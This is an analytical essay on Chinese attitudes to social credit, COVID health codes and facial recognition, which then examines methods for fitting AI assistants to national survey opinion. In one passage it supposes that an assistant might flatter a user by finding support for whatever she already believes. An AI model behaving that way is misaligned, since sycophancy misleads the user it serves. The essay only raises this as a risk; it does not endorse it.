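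In a survey, either of these two might well have chosen "somewhat approve". They are not lying or badly informed, so neither a list experiment nor a message about repression would reveal their resignation. An interviewer can also miss it, because a person who has given up objecting may sincerely repeat the official reasons for a policy.

Some of the unease may come from the interview questions. Trauth-Goik notes that a few that Ollier-Malaterre asked repeated foreign misconceptions, such as that buying alcohol could lower a person's score. Participants who found this disturbing were reacting to a system that does not exist. But these errors don't explain the fatalism about cameras and phone payments, which resembles the resignation about data collection that researchers have found in Western countries.

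Defenders of the approval figures can point out that interviewees did voice criticism. Kostka's interviewees complained about unfair scores and special treatment for the powerful, and Wang found that people in Shanghai talked freely about politics among friends. This is good evidence against the suspicion that everyone was too afraid to speak, but weaker evidence against the objection that respondents are resigned to the system, because people who see no way out of a system can still complain about it. Criticism of unfair scoring is also fairly safe, since officials have told local governments to stop punishing people for trivial offences.

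The strength of people's approval is better evidence of whether they are just resigned. Half of Kostka's respondents strongly approved of social credit, which would be an odd answer from someone resigned to it. Resignation is more plausible among the 30 percent who somewhat approved. Most Chinese acceptance of facial recognition in public was also mild, so resignation could explain much more of it than of the approval of social credit.

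## What people did: health codes, protests and lawsuits

When people get a chance to refuse surveillance, those who are merely resigned to it may act differently from those who like it, so their behavior is a useful check on stated approval. The pandemic gave people several chances to refuse. Between 2020 and 2022, nearly everyone in China needed a government health code on their phone. The code applied to far more people than the blacklists do, though it was not a social credit scheme or a face scan.

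### How the health code worked

Tencent and Alibaba, the companies behind WeChat and Alipay, developed the first health codes with officials in Shenzhen and Hangzhou in early February 2020. In *When Grid Meets Web*, Patricia Thornton of Oxford University describes the data they used. Users entered their ID number, recent travel and any symptoms in one of the two apps. The system added location data from public transport, phone masts and the QR codes people scanned at entrances. Local governments contributed data such as where confirmed cases had clustered.

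The app then showed a code in one of three colours. Green let the holder move freely. Yellow meant a moderate risk and a week of isolation, and red meant a high risk and two weeks of quarantine. People with a yellow or red code also needed a series of negative tests to get a green one.

China had no single national health code, just as it has no single social credit score. Koetse, in *Goodbye, Health Code*, counts at least 31 regional versions, and in Jiangsu Province the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou and Wuxi each had their own. Local officials could also change the rules. In Suzhou, they had Alibaba's programmers add a revocable "provisionally safe" status for the city's 8 million migrant workers. The Chinese codes controlled where people could go, whereas phone apps in Germany and the United States mostly used Bluetooth to warn people that they had been near someone infected. The Alipay version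 also sent users' locations to a server run by the local police, according to a *New York Times* analysis that Thornton cites.

No law clearly required anyone to install the health code app. But people needed a green code to take a train or enter a shopping mall, so few could do without one. *Living in the era of codes* calls this "soft coercion".

### Approval in the first year

In June 2020, four months after the codes appeared, Kostka and her colleague Sabrina Habich-Sobiegalla asked internet users in three countries about contact-tracing apps, which they defined to include the health code. The table shows results from their paper, *Covid-19 contact tracing apps*.

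| | China | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 2,201 | 2,083 | 2,180 |
| Accept the apps, strongly or somewhat (%) | 80 | 41 | 39 |
| Trust government institutions "a lot" (%) | 78 | 20 | 8 |
| Believe the pandemic is a conspiracy (%) | 3 | 13 | 21 |

Respondents in the three countries were judging very different products. The Chinese code was already in use, and a green code let people back into shops and offices. The German app came out on 16 June, during the month of the survey, and could only warn its users. In every country, people who thought the apps worked were more likely to accept them, and that view was more common in China. Usefulness probably explains part of the 39-point gap between China and Germany.

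The Chinese figure for trust is also 17 points higher than the 61 percent in Kostka's 2019 facial recognition survey, while the German and American figures fell by two or three points. In June 2020 China had the virus largely under control, and many people may have credited the government for that. They may also have become more careful about criticizing it during a national emergency. Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla say that readers should discount the Chinese trust figure somewhat for self-censorship, and that refusing a technology the government endorses can be difficult.

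A month later, 5,928 respondents to a *People's Daily* poll rated the health codes 8.49 out of 10 on average, according to *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Health Code Apps*. *People's Daily* is the Party's own newspaper, and the poll asked how well the codes worked, which a person could rate highly while disliking being tracked.

People were much less keen on keeping the health code after the emergency. In May 2020 health officials in Hangzhou proposed to "normalize" it. In a Weibo poll of some 6,600 users, 86 percent voted against the idea, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. Anyone could vote, and angry people are more likely to do so, so the poll doesn't measure opinion in Hangzhou. But more than 5,000 people were willing to oppose a government plan on a platform that censors monitor.

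### Suzhou's civility code

On 3 September 2020 Suzhou, a city of 10 million people, added a "civility code" to its health code app. *Suzhou's controversial behavior scoring system triggers heated debate* (Li, 2020) reports that users started with 1,000 points for behaviour in traffic and another 1,000 for volunteering. Traffic offences lowered the first score and voluntary work raised the second. Officials planned to add rubbish sorting and dining habits. High scorers could get cheaper bus rides or film tickets, but the local police wrote in an article that the scores might also serve as a reference for warnings and punishments.

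Internet users called the scheme "suffocating" and "pointless", and the city backed down within days. AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020) reports that the trial lasted three days, and China Daily's *Vanity app goes against modern governance* (2020) refers to its "quick demise". But in Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on ‘Civility Code’ for Monitoring Residents*, the official Liu Weiwen blamed "slight misunderstandings" and promised to introduce the code once it was fully developed. He said 5,000 people in one district had registered and liked it.

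This was the period's clearest case of people objecting to algorithmic control itself, because nobody had yet lost anything over a low score. The journalist Shu Shengxiang argued that no one has the right to set criteria for how civilized a person is, because nobody can measure moral qualities fairly. The Shanghai lawyer Ding Jinkun called the score discriminatory and thought the city should simply apply its laws to people who break them. Others had narrower objections. Wu Shenkuo, an internet law specialist in Beijing, thought the city could use the code for rewards, as long as it did not punish people with it or link it to jobs, housing or social insurance.

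The protest is hard to reconcile with blanket approval of social credit, since the civility code was much closer than Sesame Credit to what critics abroad have in mind. It fits better with surveys with questions about particular behaviours. A few months earlier, about two in five of Chuncheng Liu's urban respondents had not supported the monitoring of rubbish sorting. Even a small minority can produce many complaints. If 5 percent of Suzhou's residents had opposed the code and one in a hundred of those had posted a complaint, there would have been 5,000 complaints. Most of the critics may not have lived in Suzhou.

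Criticism was also fairly safe, because it targeted a city government and the state press soon joined in. A *China Daily* editorial called it "ridiculous and impossible" to express a person's moral integrity through an app, but praised the health code as a practical tool that the public had accepted. That distinction suited the central government, but the Hangzhou vote suggests that many internet users made it too.

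One Suzhou woman, surnamed Mao, told Sixth Tone that after reading the criticism she realized powerful people could abuse the code. She still expected to register once the city officially introduced it, because it would be convenient. She said WeChat and Alipay had not been mandatory either, and "they all get you eventually". If she had registered, the city would have counted her as a satisfied user despite her concern about abuse.

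### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan Province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. In June many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had not been near anyone infected. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported their accusations on 15 June, and the city's anti-corruption authority confirmed them a week later.

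Officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had scanned the city's code from elsewhere, often while planning a trip. One woman in Qingdao had her Zhengzhou code turn red, and a week later her Qingdao code turned red too, though she had never left home.

The city punished five officials. Feng Xianbin, who had decided on the red codes with his deputy, lost his post. Another of the five ran the local Party department for "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. Two days later, a National Health Commission official said that changing codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic was absolutely forbidden, according to Global Times' *Changing people's health codes for reasons other than epidemic control forbidden* (2022).

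This time people objected to the abuse of the code. Internet users mocked it as a "good citizen certificate", and one wrote, in a comment Thornton quotes, that unrestricted public power was China's biggest epidemic. Depositors wanted to know how health officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. Hu Xijin, a well-known nationalist commentator who wanted the codes to keep working, warned that such misuse could undermine the legitimacy of the fight against COVID.

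Sixth Tone found that depositors' codes were still turning red the month after the five were punished. When several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that summer, police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

The affair made national headlines, so information control had failed to hide this abuse. But the coverage presented it as the work of a few local officials who acted without authorization. Readers who accepted that account could condemn the officials and still trust the system.

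### The protests of November 2022

By late 2022 the Omicron variant was spreading too easily for lockdowns to stop it, and local governments were imposing them more often. On 24 November at least ten people died in a fire in a locked-down part of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Over the following weekend people protested in many cities and on university campuses, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Their demands ranged from ending the zero-COVID policy to Xi Jinping's resignation. The police soon broke up the protests.

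Researchers at the University of California San Diego had surveyed about 1,000 urban internet users that autumn, before the fire. Doshay, Guang and colleagues report in *How (Un)popular is COVID-Zero?* that 38 percent had quarantined at home for at least a week and 7 percent had been in a quarantine centre. Almost 80 percent of those who had quarantined at home wanted the policy changed, compared with 64 percent of those who had never quarantined. The difference is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, though people in badly run cities may have had other reasons to be unhappy. Most people in both groups wanted to keep the policy but change its details.

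Direct survey questions therefore revealed discontent with zero-COVID before the street protests began. About seven in ten respondents told a pollster that a policy closely associated with Xi needed changing, so preference falsification can't have been strong enough to hide that discontent. It may well have hidden more radical views. The survey did not ask whether Xi should resign, and the people who chanted for his resignation in Shanghai would be unlikely to call for it on a survey form.

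The protesters' main grievance was lockdown. Health codes helped enforce the lockdowns, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why China’s COVID-tracking QR codes raise surveillance concerns* mentions recent cases in which authorities had used the codes to block demonstrations. But people who wanted to leave their homes had reason to protest whether guards checked a phone or a paper pass, so the protests reveal little about what people thought of the codes themselves.

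On 7 December the government issued ten measures that ended most restrictions, and people no longer needed a green code to travel. The protests probably hastened this decision, but they were not the only cause. The government had issued twenty guidelines to ease the policy before the fire, and cases were rising anyway.

Many internet users said goodbye to their "green horse", a pun on the Chinese for "green code", and some were proud of having kept theirs for three years. But in December 2023, during a wave of respiratory illness, people in several provinces noticed that the codes still appeared in government apps. *Chinese residents fear the return of COVID-era controls* (Tsui, 2023) describes their alarm. It was also unclear what had happened to the data, and *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps* questions whether officials had a legitimate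 reason to keep it.

### Opinion before and after

Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla asked their question only once. The closest thing to a repeat is a survey that Andrew MacDonald of Duke Kunshan University ran in March 2021, when there were few restrictions, and again in March 2023. According to a summary of his October 2023 presentation by Lisa Vickers of Cambridge University's Centre for Geopolitics, acceptance of data tracking had risen a great deal, and respondents were more comfortable with tracking by the central government than by local governments or companies.

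MacDonald concludes that people accept the basic case for monitoring, and he sees the November protests as expressing a specific grievance. But Shanghai, which had gone through a long and badly managed lockdown in the spring of 2022, was an exception. Respondents there felt much more negative about monitoring by both central and local government than in 2021.

By March 2023 the codes were also gone. Respondents in most cities could approve of monitoring in general without expecting it to confine them the next day, and relief may have led them to judge the past three years kindly. Vickers gives no percentages, so it is impossible to say how large the rise was or whether Shanghai's fall exceeded the margin of error for a single city.

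Chen and Zhan's experiment, from the same spring, found only lukewarm support for tracking phones' locations, with the pandemic travel code given as an example. The 2020 survey found much stronger support, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so the gap doesn't prove a decline. Chen and Zhan's result does suggest that MacDonald's respondents would have been less accepting if he had asked them about phone tracking.

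The San Diego researchers have tracked broader attitudes through sixteen surveys. In *China from the Ground Up*, Liu, Guang and colleagues report that trust in the central government fell to its lowest level in 2022, at about 7.1 out of 10. Pride in the political system and belief that it can solve problems fell by around 0.2 points on a five-point scale from their peak about a year earlier. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, two samples of 1,000 can differ by about 0.09 points by chance, so the drop is probably real, but it is small for a period that included the harshest lockdowns and the most widespread protests in decades.

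### Refusing face scans

Some people fought facial recognition in court instead, partly because companies were the ones demanding the scans. The best-known case began in October 2019, when Hangzhou Safari Park told annual pass holders they would have to register their faces. Guo Bing, who taught law at a university in Hangzhou, had bought a pass that let him in with his fingerprint. He refused to register his face, asked for his money back, and sued.

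In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to pay Guo 1,038 yuan and delete his facial data. Both sides appealed. In April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints. Guo won because the park had changed the terms of a contract without his agreement. The judges did not find that facial recognition at the gate was unlawful, and they rejected his request to declare the park's rules invalid.

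His objection was also limited. He had let the park take his fingerprints, but he objected to a company requiring a face scan for something he had already paid for. Most respondents to the Guangzhou newspaper's 2019 survey also wanted an alternative to face scans.

The authorities have since required such alternatives. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court instructed judges to side with residents who want an alternative to face scans for entering their housing estate. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on facial recognition, which took effect on 1 June. If another method achieves the same purpose, organizations may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity. They also may not install the technology in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms, and they must register with the authorities if they store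 facial data on 100,000 people or more.

The 2025 rules still allow facial recognition in public places where public security requires it, provided there are signs. They restrain hotels and property managers much more than the police. This matches the four-country survey, in which far more Chinese respondents accepted the central government as an operator than accepted private companies. But the rules don't confirm the survey result, because a government has its own reasons to restrain companies before it restrains the police.

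Lawsuits are also a biased record of what people object to. A citizen can sue a safari park with some hope of winning, but a suit over police cameras would be expensive, risky and probably futile. So even if courts hear only complaints about companies, people may still object to what the state does.

### What conduct can show

Almost everyone used the health code, but that isn't evidence of approval, because people needed a green code to buy groceries whether they liked the system or not. The same applies to the high compliance with pandemic controls in general that Cai and Mason describe for the first two years. Participation in voluntary schemes is better evidence, because people who disapprove can stay out. When Rongcheng made its points voluntary, residents mostly lost interest in them.

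Even people's free choices can mislead researchers about their opinions. Economists call it the "privacy paradox" when people say they worry about their data and then give it away for small rewards. Chen's *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* gives two common interpretations, that the worries are not credible or that people are resigned because managing their privacy is too much work. Mao's plan to register for a code she distrusted fits the second. A researcher who saw only her registration would misjudge her opinion, which a survey might have captured.

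Protesters are not a representative sample of the population. Many of those who protested in November 2022 were students, and if 100,000 people had joined, to take a hypothetical figure, they would have made up less than 0.01 percent of the population. They could have been part of a furious majority or a small minority who cared a great deal. The list experiments by Carter and her co-authors suggest that fear keeps many people from protesting, so the size of a crowd probably understates discontent, but nobody knows by how much.

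A sudden protest may reflect a small change in what people think others will do, and little change in what they privately believe. So if people turned against zero-COVID within a weekend, it doesn't follow that they had been hiding their opposition all along. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, one will join if one other person is rioting, one if two others are, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up rioting. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first rioter acts alone and nobody follows, even though the two crowds hold almost identical views.

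People's actions are more useful for choosing among interpretations of the high approval figures when we look at what they objected to. If the figures reflected a sincere preference for being monitored and scored in general, the reaction in Suzhou would be puzzling. If they reflected preference falsification, meaning that people hid their real views, we would expect calm survey answers followed by an outburst. The calls for Xi to resign fit that pattern, but the general discontent with zero-COVID does not, because respondents had already expressed it openly.

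Approval of monitoring fell in Shanghai after its harsh lockdown, and people who had quarantined trusted the government less, as the limited-information reading predicts. But elsewhere, acceptance of tracking seems to have risen after three years in which everyone had learned what a red code meant, so ignorance can hardly explain their approval.

The reading based on different conceptions of order and trust explains these cases best, because people mostly objected to what seemed arbitrary. Depositors objected to red codes that had nothing to do with a virus, Guo objected to a new condition on an old contract, and most city dwellers in 2022 preferred a better-run policy to none. But this reading is easier to fit to the evidence than the others, since almost any protest can be described afterwards as a protest against arbitrary treatment. A fairer test would be to ask respondents in advance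 which uses of a system they would consider illegitimate, then see whether they resist those uses.

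## Fitting AI assistants to national opinion on privacy and surveillance

Unlike lawsuits and protests, which show what people reject, surveys give developers numbers they can train an assistant to match. Anyone who wants an assistant to suit Chinese users will therefore be tempted to use survey results as the standard. Researchers already use them to measure how closely AI models agree with the people of each country.

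### Scoring a model against a country

The best-known version of the method comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, it compared the probability a language model gave to each option with the share of people in each country who chose that option.

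Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the model's distribution of answers, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two, then:

distance = √(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

With base-2 logarithms, similarity is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. A country's score is its average similarity over all questions.

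Suppose a question about social credit has only two answers, approve or not. The table gives the scores of three imaginary models if 80 percent of people approve and if only 55 percent privately do. The lower figure is about what one of the larger corrections for hidden dissent would give.

| Model's answers | Similarity if 80% approve | Similarity if 55% approve |
|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 0.67 | 0.48 |
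| Approves 80% of the time | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Approves half the time | 0.73 | 0.96 |

A model that fits the survey perfectly could therefore be further from private opinion than one that answers at random. The developer would not notice, because the benchmark contains only the answers people gave the pollster. A model also scores higher for reproducing disagreement, so one that always gives the majority answer scores lowest in both columns.

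When the questions didn't mention a country, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But its answers didn't closely match American opinion. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

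The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes so far that they became stereotypes. About 42 percent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally acceptable, and 31 percent call it unacceptable. When the prompt mentioned Russia, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent and "acceptable", the most common Russian answer, less than 1 percent.

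Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. For example, 57 percent of Turkish respondents thought the government should be able to prevent statements calling for violent protests. The model chose this answer when asked in English how a Turk would respond, but chose the free speech answer when asked in Turkish.

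### Newer models and different prompts

More recent models have similar problems. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 language-country combinations. It compared four kinds of prompt: the question in the local language, a statement that the user is from the country, an instruction to answer as if from there, and a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

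The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of the matching population, compared with the same model's answers in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
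| Answer as if from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Even the larger gains are modest. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model chose one option per question while people in every country disagree. On a question with two options, a single answer scores best by matching the majority, unlike under Durmus and colleagues' method, which favours reproducing how opinion is split.

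Telling GPT-5.4 where the user came from moved its answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to national opinion. A user who mentions her country in passing may therefore get a different answer that is hardly closer to public opinion there.

China was among the countries where asking for predictions worked best, but the gains came mostly from religion and other broad values. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. The benchmark counts this as an error, but if some respondents overstate their trust, the model's lower estimate could be closer to what they privately think. Wedgwood and colleagues also exclude people who gave no substantive answer, which removes some who find political questions uncomfortable.

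Three of their questions are about whether a government should have the right to film people in public, to monitor e-mails and other internet traffic, or to collect information about residents without their knowledge. The researchers group these with 19 others under "democratic pluralism", so the group's score is a poor measure of attitudes to surveillance in particular. An average of the three surveillance questions would also hide important differences, since Chen and Zhan found that Chinese internet users favoured public cameras but opposed the analysis of their chats and searches.

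The way researchers ask can also affect the opinions they measure. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) put the same three items to models but told them to return only ratings from 1 to 4. A person who asks an assistant about street cameras would normally get several paragraphs, and a model forced to pick a number may take a side that its usual answer avoids. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that using only a model's most likely answer misestimates its agreement with survey respondents, compared with sampling many answers.

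Refusals distort the results further. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts in Wedgwood and colleagues' test, and its score is based only on those answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which fine-tunes models to match national answers more closely, notes that models were more likely to refuse some candidate questions. If researchers avoid such questions, they will learn least about sensitive topics such as surveillance.

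### What companies and the Chinese state allow

A developer can adapt an assistant to a country without changing the assistant's political stance. The assistant can answer in Chinese, use a suitable level of formality, and tell users about the central government's 2019 decision that local social credit scores may bring rewards but not penalties. A resident of Suzhou needs this information whether or not she likes scoring. Telling her that scoring is good because most people in China think so would change the assistant's political stance.

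According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localizing ChatGPT may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI is testing a localized version for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum. But the same statement says that local relevance means "reflecting cultural norms and values", and it is hard to reflect a country's values on surveillance without affecting the substance of an answer about it.

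OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, contains a similar limit. Except where the law requires it, localization may override only "guidelines", the lowest level of instruction. This rule binds OpenAI's own consumer products. The company encourages outside developers who build on its models to follow it but doesn't require them to, so a developer could probably build an assistant that praises social credit. No one may use the models to facilitate mass surveillance or persecution. That ban might prevent an assistant from designing a system to score a city's residents, but it wouldn't prevent one from discussing whether the city should have such a system.

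Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude asks for balanced information on political questions and no unsolicited political opinions, a default that businesses using Claude may change within limits. It says that what is appropriate on controversial subjects may vary between regions and cultures. It also lists "freedom from undue surveillance" among the values Claude should weigh, and gives the surveillance of dissidents as an example of illegitimate power. The word "undue" leaves open how much surveillance is too much, a point on which many people disagree.

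Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services offered to the public in China to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. It doesn't require anyone to endorse city scoring systems, and state newspapers criticized Suzhou's civility code. But a provider that fears punishment has good reason to keep its assistant from mentioning that such systems have been used against petitioners. The assistant could then lack the same facts as the public whose approval it is supposed to reflect.

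### Four ways to answer one question

A user in a Chinese city might ask an assistant whether the city should score residents' conduct. The table shows four rules a developer could adopt and how well each works when survey figures are faulty.

| Rule | Answer | If the figure is inflated | If people lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the national majority | Yes, it should | The answer is wrong if true support is below half | The assistant repeats an uninformed view as advice |
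| Present the national spread of views | Most approve, some are neutral, few object | Objectors look rarer than they are | The user learns what others think, but not what they didn't know |
| Give the same balanced answer everywhere | The main facts and arguments on both sides | No effect | The user gets the missing facts if the developer includes them |
| Follow the user's stated values | Advice based on what she says she wants | No effect, though she may hide her own views | The advice is only as good as the facts the assistant adds |

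A developer who wants an assistant to match majority opinion first has to choose a survey. The 80 percent approval in Kostka's survey comes mostly from people who knew social credit as a commercial score. MERICS asked students about a single score, which is closer to the user's question, but their approval fell from 53 to 29 percent after they read about its benefits and dangers. Whether the assistant recommends scoring would therefore depend on which figure the developer used.

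An assistant that presents the spread of views can explain what each figure measures. It could also tell the user how old the 80 percent figure is, and that support was lower when people judged particular behaviours. Without such explanations, the figures could do harm even if the assistant recommends nothing. A user who hears that 1 percent of people disapprove of social credit may keep her doubts to herself. Similarly, critical videos in the Chinese experiment lost their effect once viewers learned how many others disliked the critics.

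Giving the same balanced answer everywhere avoids relying on opinion figures, but someone still has to decide what counts as balanced. A Western developer might present the issue as privacy against security and barely mention fraud, which is what Chinese supporters talk about most. A good answer would cover the benefits to honest traders and the enforcement of unpaid court judgments, as well as the punishment of petitioners and arbitrary scores. The assistant should also use different laws and examples in Suzhou than in Munich, even if it is equally even-handed in both.

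If a user says online sellers have cheated her twice and she wants to know whom to trust, an assistant that follows her values can point out that a record of dishonest companies would help her more than a scheme that gives residents points for volunteering. If she wants quieter neighbours, the advice would be different. The assistant doesn't need national polling figures to give either answer. The danger is that it could flatter her by finding support for whatever she already seems to believe. She may also be as guarded with a chatbot as with a pollster, especially if she thinks the authorities can read the conversation.

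An assistant can combine most of these approaches by giving everyone the same main facts and arguments, relating them to the user's aims, and adding survey results if the user asks what others think. Endorsing the majority view doesn't fit with the rest, because it means taking a side on the user's behalf.

### The case for local answers

A developer who applies one standard everywhere still spreads a particular group's values, probably Western ones, since the default answers in Durmus and colleagues' study were closer to Western opinion in surveys. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that models' usual candidate answers had an average coverage of only 15 percent for traditional values, and that a method designed to produce more varied answers raised this to 60 percent. If people in China want more monitoring because courts and inspectors have failed them, an assistant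 that treats this wish as a misunderstanding is rude and unhelpful.

Another argument for matching national opinion is based on autonomy. In its account of how the Model Spec works, OpenAI argues that it would be making very broad moral judgments if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. Few people in China had any say in what an American company considers good, and matching Chinese opinion at least gives them some influence.

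These are good reasons to let people in China shape an assistant's answers, but weaker reasons to do so through an approval figure. A developer can respect users by asking what they care about, and can reduce Western bias by including arguments that Chinese supporters and critics actually make. Developing a model locally doesn't ensure that it matches local opinion better. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a small model built for Arabic. When they asked it to predict how people in three Arab countries would answer, its answers moved slightly further from those people's actual opinions, while the four larger models' answers moved closer.

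### Controlled opinion and minorities

The main objection to fitting an assistant to national opinion in China is that the state influences that opinion. In the 2019 experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao, students' support for social credit fell after they read about its use for repression. An assistant fitted to the opinions people held before learning this would pass on the effects of information control to users who asked for advice. Media and governments shape opinion in every country, and a defender of localization can point out that nobody suggests ignoring American views for that reason. But a developer can still ask whether people were free to hear the other side, and in China they often weren't.

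A national figure also hides minorities. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged answers within each country and that it is unclear what to do when people in a country disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that every country it surveyed has substantial groups on different sides of major value divides, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with social groups across Europe for the same reason. Even 1 percent of China's adults is about 11 million people. An assistant that matched national opinion on facial recognition would largely leave out the views of Uighurs, whom surveys rarely represent adequately.

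Showing the spread of opinion helps the minorities that surveys reach, but not people who are missing from the sample or afraid to answer.

Matching local opinion can also conflict with human rights. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models and found that those less aligned with Western values were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. The researchers used the Universal Declaration and regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa, so they weren't merely measuring distance from the West. But three of the five models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, also judged the answers for violations, and the five differed in age and training as well as in values. With so few models, the researchers can't show that cultural variety caused the difference.

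### When assistants shape the next survey

A thermometer that warmed the room would eventually give a correct reading of a temperature it had helped to create. Assistants that match survey results could affect opinion in a similar way. Suppose a share *a* of people privately approve of social credit, a survey reports a share *s*, and an assistant gives approving answers with probability *s* and disapproving ones otherwise. Each year everyone asks once, and a share *p* of those who hear an answer they disagree with adopt it. Private approval then changes by:

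*p* × [*s*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *s*)*a*] = *p*(*s* − *a*)

If the survey is accurate, *s* equals *a* and opinion stays the same on average. If the survey figure is 80 percent, private approval is 55 percent and *p* is 4 percent, private approval rises by one point in the first year. After ten years it reaches about 63 percent if the survey figure stays at 80. An assistant that always gave the majority's answer would raise it to about 70 percent in the same period. The inflated figure would slowly become more accurate, and a developer could mistake this for proof that the survey had been right from the start.

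The numbers are invented, and friends, newspapers and personal experience also shape real people's opinions. But the direction of the change doesn't depend on the exact rate of persuasion.

Assistants could also influence survey results without changing anyone's mind. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tests whether models can stand in for World Values Survey respondents. If pollsters used model-generated answers to fill gaps in a Chinese sample, and developers then fitted new models to the results, the developers would be treating earlier models' guesses as public opinion. The gaps would be largest among people who are hard to reach or unwilling to talk, and guesses about these people are also the hardest to check.

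A balanced assistant also influences opinion, for instance by telling people about punished petitioners, but its developer doesn't use the resulting opinions to decide what it says next. An error in one survey therefore isn't passed on to the next version. Developers who do rely on surveys could measure their assistant's influence by comparing people who use it with people who don't. It would be better to give a randomly chosen group access and ask everyone the same questions a year later. The comparison would get harder as assistants spread, because even people without access would hear the assistant's answers from friends and colleagues.

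## What a global value target should take from the findings

A developer who decides not to match each country's majority still has to decide how the approval figures should count. This is hardest with a global value target, a single set of values for an assistant that people use everywhere. The four main positions on this question differ partly over the facts, but mostly over why anyone's approval should matter.

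### Four positions

One option is to count stated preferences without adjusting them. Adults are entitled to judge how much order they want and what they will give up for it. A foreign researcher who discounts a Chinese respondent's "yes" replaces her judgment with his own, which he has no authority to do. Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, quotes Kant's remark that paternalism is "the greatest despotism imaginable", because it treats people as material for a reformer to shape.

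This argument is for respecting what a person thinks, so it gives no reason to count an answer she gave out of fear. Correcting the record to show that she privately disagrees does not overrule her. People who want to respect stated preferences should therefore accept corrections for preference falsification, if researchers can measure it, and resist only corrections for ignorance.

Others would count what people would want if they were informed and free to speak. Their main premise is that people usually want a thing because of what they believe about it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his request but doesn't help him. A respondent may be in Fred's position if she likes social credit because she thinks it catches swindlers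 and has never heard of its use against petitioners.

Philosophers have used the same idea to define what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, in which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Loeb also quotes Richard Brandt, who asks which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning thorough criticism by facts and logic. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, while Railton requires full information. The difference matters under censorship because the authorities influence which facts count as established.

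Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. Nobody can calculate this for a chatbot, but some of his safeguards are useful for weighing survey answers.

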